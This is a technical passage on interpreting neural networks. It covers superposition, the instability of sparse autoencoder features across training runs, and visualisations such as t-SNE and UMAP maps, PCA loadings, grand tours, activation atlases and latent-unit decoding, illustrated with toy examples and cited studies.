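Even a unit with a special role may be hard to interpret because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) synthesised images for units near the end of an image classifier and repeatedly got hybrids, including one of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

The superposition hypothesis explains them by a shortage of units. A network may need to represent more features, meaning properties of the input such as the presence of a boat, than it has units. If the features rarely occur together, it can give each one a combination of units. Here are three features in two units:

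| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 1 | 1 |

Both units are polysemantic, since unit 1 is active for dogs and boats and unit 2 for cars and boats. But the next layer can still separate all three, with one unit for each:

dog: ReLU(u₁ − u₂)

car: ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

boat: ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

For each photograph, the correct unit outputs 1 and the other two output 0. The arrangement fails when a photograph contains both a dog and a car, because the layer then outputs (1, 1), the same as for a boat. The arrangement works only if such photographs are rare.

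Many researchers therefore interpret directions rather than units. In this layer, the direction (1, 1) represents "boat". But what a direction means can also depend on how far along it an input lies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling a layer's activations can switch later units on or off. Doubling the activations for the dog gives (2, 0), which makes the next layer's "boat" unit output 1.

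Superposition may also explain why units match so poorly between networks. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate that if a unit in one network mixes n independent features equally and a unit in another responds to only one of them, the correlation between the two units is 1/√n. With three features, the correlation is 0.58, even if both networks represent the same features.

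To see whether this happens in practice, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small models, from different starting weights, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The two models in a pair distributed their shared features differently over their units, and almost no unit had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to recover the separate features, and compared the recovered features instead of the units. The soft-matching score rose sharply for the models with 16 and 32 units. It fell for those with 8, probably because the two models had stored few of the same features.

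For a layer in superposition, ignoring single units loses less information than it seems. The column for unit 1 suggests the label "dog", which is wrong for every boat, while the distances between activation vectors keep all three photographs apart. The missing information is which directions represent features, and a map does not identify those either.

### Sparse autoencoders and the search for better units

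A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is meant to find those directions. It takes an activation vector h from the network under study, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations z, and tries to rebuild h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², usually with a penalty for using many features at once. TopK versions instead keep only the k largest activations and set the others to zero.

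An SAE trained on the layer above could learn the features "dog", "car" and "boat". It could also rebuild the boat's vector, (1, 1), by adding "dog" and "car", but that would take two active features instead of one, and SAE training favors fewer. This preference lets an SAE separate features in superposition, but it can also mislead. If the network really did represent a photograph of a dog beside a car as the sum of two features, training would still favor adding a single feature for the pair.

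Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every combination, with two active at a time, but a larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. They found signs of this in GPT-2, where a second SAE trained on the feature directions of the first split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

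Leask and colleagues also moved features from large SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which shows that the small SAE had missed information, while others duplicated information it already had. The researchers see no sign that larger SAEs will lead to a complete, final list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing whichever size suits the task.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but from different starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a feature in the other SAE. For the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. For the much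 smaller Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 were shared. Many unshared features had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, so a clear description doesn't mean that another run would find the same feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. About 52% of the features had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of runs. This looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's results, but the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and a match only had to agree in decoder weights.

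The type of SAE matters too:

| Type of SAE | Active features per input | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

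The older ReLU design is the most stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. JumpReLU is as accurate as the larger TopK version and has a third as many unstable features, though it uses more features per input. Longer training helped only up to a point. In the main TopK setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion words and word fragments.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features matter less. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tend to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

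The unstable features point in different directions from run to run, but together they cover much the same part of the activation space, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Within that plane, no set of axes is clearly better for an SAE than another, so the problem of arbitrary axes, which SAEs were supposed to solve, returns on a smaller scale.

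As a control, they trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no features reappeared across runs, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Checking whether a feature reappears is therefore a useful test of its description, provided that the runs are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned that a popular public collection of SAEs had used one random seed throughout, which may explain why other researchers had matched its features so successfully across layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, a design meant to be more stable, to shared starting weights. Its own training method improved agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

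Conclusions that do not depend on any particular feature may hold even when the features differ between SAE runs. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, found that matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. But its measure of how localised the causal effects are was stable across separately trained physics networks.

An SAE gives individual units no special role either. As with a prototype autoencoder, rotating the activation vectors and the SAE's weights together changes neither the feature activations nor the loss. In principle, someone could therefore rebuild the points from the full table of Euclidean distances, train an SAE on them and find the same features. They would lack only the mapping from those features to the units, which they would need to find or change the features in the network.

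The summaries people use, such as t-SNE maps, contain much less information than the complete table. The digit network of Li and colleagues explains an image by 15 distances, too few to fix the position of a point in its 40-dimensional latent space. These summaries lose directions as well as axes, and the loss of directions is the bigger problem for someone who wants to interpret features rather than units.

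## Adding unit information to maps and prototypes

A t-SNE map leaves out a layer's units, but people have several ways of adding information about them. They colour a map by one unit's activation, map the units themselves, or change one latent unit and decode the result. Some of these pictures do show something about a unit, but that information comes from a source other than the distances between activation vectors, such as a column of the activation table or the weights of a decoder. These pictures therefore don't contradict the rotation argument, which covers only what someone can work out from those distances.

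### Colouring a map by one unit

t-SNE first decides where each input goes, and then the researcher shades every point by one unit's value. For the toy layer of dogs and cats, indoors and outdoors, the map is a square. If its sides are parallel to the edges of the page, the dogs can be on the right and the outdoor photographs at the top. Shading by unit 1 ("dog") then darkens the right side, and shading by unit 2 ("outdoors") darkens the top.

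The copy of the layer turned by 45 degrees has the same map, but its first unit shades it differently:

| Photograph | Corner of the map | Unit 1, original layer | Unit 1, turned layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | Bottom right | 1 | 0.71 |
| Dog outdoors | Top right | 1 | 0 |
| Cat indoors | Bottom left | 0 | 0 |
| Cat outdoors | Top left | 0 | −0.71 |

In the rotated layer, the shading fades from one corner to the opposite corner. The two pictures differ only in their shading, which comes from the unit's column. Listing the four values beside the photographs would show as much about what activates the unit.

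The map adds information about whether the inputs that activate the unit are neighbours in the layer. If the dark points form two distant clumps, the unit may respond to two unrelated things, though t-SNE can also split one group in two. A unit with a single clear meaning can darken points all over the map. If a layer groups photographs by species, for example, an "outdoors" unit will darken some points in every clump.

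### Mapping units instead of inputs

A map can also have one point per unit, using each unit's column instead of an activation vector. Units with similar columns then end up near each other. Suppose the toy layer has a third unit with the values 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0. Its squared distance is 0.02 from unit 1 and 1.82 from unit 2, so the map should put units 1 and 3 together and unit 2 apart.

Rotating the layer mixes the columns, so it can change this map. The squared distance between units 1 and 2 is 2 in the original layer and 4 in the rotated copy. The rotation argument does not apply here, because its first premise is about distances between rows.

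But a map of units doesn't show which inputs activate them. Suppose "dog indoors" and "cat outdoors" exchange their activation vectors. Unit 1 is now active for outdoor photographs and unit 2 for dogs, but the distances between units don't change, because the exchange reorders the values in every column in the same way. The map shows that units 1 and 3 behave alike, but someone still has to look at the photographs to learn what they respond to.

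### Maps of sparse-autoencoder features

Many recent maps show the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of units. Each feature has a direction in the layer, and UMAP can place features with similar directions near each other. Rotating the layer and the SAE together preserves these similarities, so the map shows which features have similar directions, but not which units each direction involves.

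*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, draws maps of this kind and describes them as exploratory and qualitative. It also compares the maps of models trained on different datasets. These comparisons need care because SAE features and UMAP layouts can both vary between runs.

There is some evidence that large regions of these maps are meaningful. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether features that tend to be active together also have similar directions. At a coarse scale they did, far more than chance would predict, and features for mathematics and code formed their own "lobe".

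Smaller groups on a map can depend on the method that produced the features. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) maps features from an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. The clusters of group crosscoder features largely matched families that researchers had already proposed for that layer, while the boundaries between families were much fuzzier with features from a standard SAE. The two maps also used different distance measures, which may explain part of the difference.

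*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) clusters SAE features without using a two-dimensional map. It links features whose directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold, treats each connected group as a cluster, and examines the activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs from each cluster. This avoids any false boundaries that UMAP might introduce.

Features with similar directions can have different effects on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) pairs features from separately trained SAEs and recommends reporting both how many pairs have similar directions and how many have matching effects on the output when removed. In DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, the share of pairs with matching effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Whether two features with matching effects would also get the same name is an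 open question.

A region of the map may also consist mostly of features that another training run would not find. Gerasimov and colleagues report that a linear boundary can separate these unstable features from the rest by their directions. The unstable features also have a lower effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies. It was 59% to 65% of the layer's width, compared with about 80% for stable features. Colouring each point by how often its feature reappears across training runs would show which regions to distrust.

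None of this names the features, but Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, use written descriptions to label features and place them on a map. They mapped 36,864 features of an SAE trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They searched 1.7 million sentences for the 16 excerpts that activated each feature most, and GPT-5-mini wrote a short description from those excerpts. Another model converted the descriptions into vectors, and a version of UMAP with several levels of detail placed similar descriptions near each other. One cluster contains features for punctuation, including sentence endings, dashes and list markers.

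This map shows which descriptions are alike, so a wrong description puts a feature in the wrong place. That has probably happened here, because the prompt marked each activating word with double angle brackets, and several descriptions treat the brackets as part of the original text. Marcílio-Jr and Eler report a group of features for "placeholder markers" such as these brackets. They present the map as a use case and do not measure its accuracy.

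Even a careful label may fit only a feature's strongest activations. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" for a feature Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The name describes the examples that activate the feature most strongly, but according to the post, most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

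### PCA scores and loadings

PCA can draw a map too. Its first axis is the direction v, of length 1, along which the inputs vary most. If mᵢ is the average of unit i, an input's position on this axis is its score:

v₁(a₁(x) − m₁) + … + v_D(a_D(x) − m_D)

The weights v₁ to v_D, called loadings, measure how much each unit contributes to the axis. The second axis is the direction, among those perpendicular to the first, along which the inputs vary most.

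The toy layer varies equally in every direction, so PCA has no reason to prefer one. To break the tie, suppose unit 1 outputs 2 for dogs instead of 1. The first axis then follows the animal:

| First PCA axis | Original layer | Turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of unit 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Loading of unit 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Score of both dogs | 1 | 1 |
| Score of both cats | −1 | −1 |

The scores agree because the axis turns with the layer. A PCA map without its loadings therefore gives no more information about units than a t-SNE map. The loadings show that unit 1 alone determines the axis in the original layer, while both units contribute equally in the turned one. t-SNE has no loadings, because a point's position on the map is not a weighted sum of its unit values.

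A large loading shows that a unit matters for a PCA axis, but not what the unit means. The earliest two-dimensional PCA map that de Bodt and colleagues could find, from 1960, shows measurements of 48 turtle shells. Its loadings are easy to interpret because someone knew what each measurement was before running PCA, but we don't have that knowledge for the units of a network.

### Tours and class-specific projections

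A PCA map shows two directions out of what may be hundreds. The grand tour, which dates from 1985, is an animation that moves smoothly from one flat projection to another and eventually comes close to every possible view. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, use it to study small image classifiers. Each unit i has a handle gᵢ, which is the spot on the screen where its axis ends. An input appears at

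a₁(x)g₁ + … + a_D(x)g_D

In the toy layer, "dog outdoors" appears at g₁ + g₂. Dragging the handle of unit 1 moves both dogs but not the cats, so this kind of map shows what a unit contributes.

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger mostly look at the final layer, where each of the ten units gives the network's confidence in one class, so each unit's handle can be labelled with that class. In a classifier of clothing, most images of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay along the edges of a triangle, so the network usually confused only two of the three classes at a time. Images of pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, which suggests that the network confused all three. UMAP isolated the three kinds of footwear but did not show this difference between two-way and three-way confusion.

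Each hidden unit has its own axis, but the axis has no label for what the unit means. To follow images from layer to layer, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger ignore rotation, which they consider much less important than stretching and nonlinear functions. This works for seeing when groups of images separate, but studying individual units still requires keeping track of their axes.

A random tour can take a long time to reach an informative view. In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) use class labels to choose the views. For each class, they find the direction along which that class's activation vectors vary most, which gives one weight per unit. The tour then moves between views that each use the directions of two classes, such as cars and trucks. Hoyt and Owen found these tours easier to interpret than random ones.

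In the middle layers of a clothing classifier, the projections also showed images of sandals falling into two groups along the sandal direction. The most extreme images were flat sandals at one end and high-heeled ones at the other. The t-SNE maps did not clearly separate the two groups.

The weights describe how a class varies, and a unit that varies within a class may not help identify that class. The two dogs in the toy layer, (1, 0) and (1, 1), differ only on unit 2, the "outdoors" unit, so the class-specific direction for "dog" has a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the "dog" unit. This is an extreme case. In the later layers of Hoyt and Owen's networks, images spread out far more along their own class's direction than along other classes' directions, so the directions there reflect the class.

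### Activation atlases

An activation atlas replaces the points of a map with synthesised images. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. They used UMAP to lay out the vectors, divided the page into a grid, and averaged the vectors in each cell. They then synthesised an image for each average, much as activation maximisation does for a single unit. If v is the average and h is the activation vector of the image so far, the search maximises

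(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine similarity, which gives the direction of h more weight than its length. The atlas of one middle layer changes from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, and finally to ground, beaches and water.

Each cell describes a combination of units. Carter and colleagues prefer combinations because networks rarely use a neuron in isolation. They compare neurons to letters and common combinations of neurons to words. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) also points out that several neurons fire together to represent a concept.

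An atlas doesn't show which units make up a combination. Each cell's average has an entry for every unit, but the atlas doesn't display these entries. If we rotated the layer, the averages would rotate with it, but the layout and the pictures would stay the same, given the same random starts.

Averaging also loses information about the inputs. In the toy layer, a cell with "dog indoors" and "cat outdoors" would have the average (0.5, 0.5), and so would a cell with the other two photographs. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong grid size can hide important features in this way. They add that an atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, and that atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare.

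An atlas can show effects on the output if researchers add information from the later layers. Carter and colleagues estimated how much each cell contributes to the network's score for the class "fireboat" and made cells transparent if they contributed little or nothing. In a middle layer, the remaining pictures showed windows, cranes and water.

Carter and colleagues also tested what the atlases suggested. One cell that supported "great white shark" resembled the red stitching on a baseball, and adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to great white shark. Across ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 images, the classification changed to the intended class about two times in five. They had chosen promising examples, and they note that many other pictures do not lead to working patches. The successful patches are still evidence that the network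 uses the combinations in those cells, but they do not show how much any single unit matters.

### Decoding after changing one latent unit

The decoder of a prototype autoencoder makes it possible to study a single latent unit directly. The researcher encodes an image as z, changes latent unit i by an amount t, and compares the two decoded pictures:

g(z) and g(z + t eᵢ)

Here g is the decoder and eᵢ is the unit's axis. The researcher supplies the unit information by choosing which unit to change, and the decoder's weights determine how the picture changes.

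If the toy layer is the latent space, "dog outdoors" is (1, 1). Lowering the first unit to 0 gives (0, 1), the vector for "cat outdoors", so a good decoder will replace the dog with a cat and keep the background. The result is easy to interpret because the unit follows one visible property and the new vector matches a real photograph.

In the turned layer, "dog outdoors" is (0, 1.41). Suppose we lower the first unit to −0.71, the value it has for "cat outdoors". This gives (−0.71, 1.41), which corresponds to (0.5, 1.5) in the original layer, halfway between dog and cat and further along the outdoor axis than any photograph. Both values occur in the data, but never together, so keeping each unit within its normal range does not guarantee a realistic vector.

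The decoder will still draw a picture for this vector. But it was trained only to reconstruct images from vectors that the encoder produced, so if this vector is far from all of those, the picture shows how the decoder extrapolates. It may be a blur or a convincing picture of something the unit does not represent. Training keeps prototypes close to encoded images, but not vectors that a researcher has altered.

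*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a related argument about SAE features in networks that represent a concept as a curved surface. Changing one feature can push the activation vector off the surface, which would explain why such changes often have weak or erratic effects. For example, suppose the realistic vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Starting from (1, 0), raising the second unit by 1 gives (1, 1), which is about 0.41 outside the circle. Moving a quarter of the way round the circle, to (0, 1), also requires lowering the first unit to 0.

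Taking small steps from several images makes this problem less likely. The researcher can also measure how far the altered vector is from the nearest encoded training image, and encode the new picture again to see whether the result is close to the altered vector.

Even a realistic picture shows only how the decoder uses the unit. The classifier uses the distances to the prototypes, and changing latent unit i by t changes the squared distance to prototype j by

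2t(zᵢ − pⱼᵢ) + t²

where pⱼᵢ is the prototype's value for that unit. In the toy network with two indoor prototypes, raising the second unit of "dog indoors" from 0 to 1 moves the dog outdoors in the picture but leaves the prediction unchanged. With the cat prototype at "cat outdoors", the same change produces the same picture, while the probability of "dog" falls from 0.88 to 0.5.
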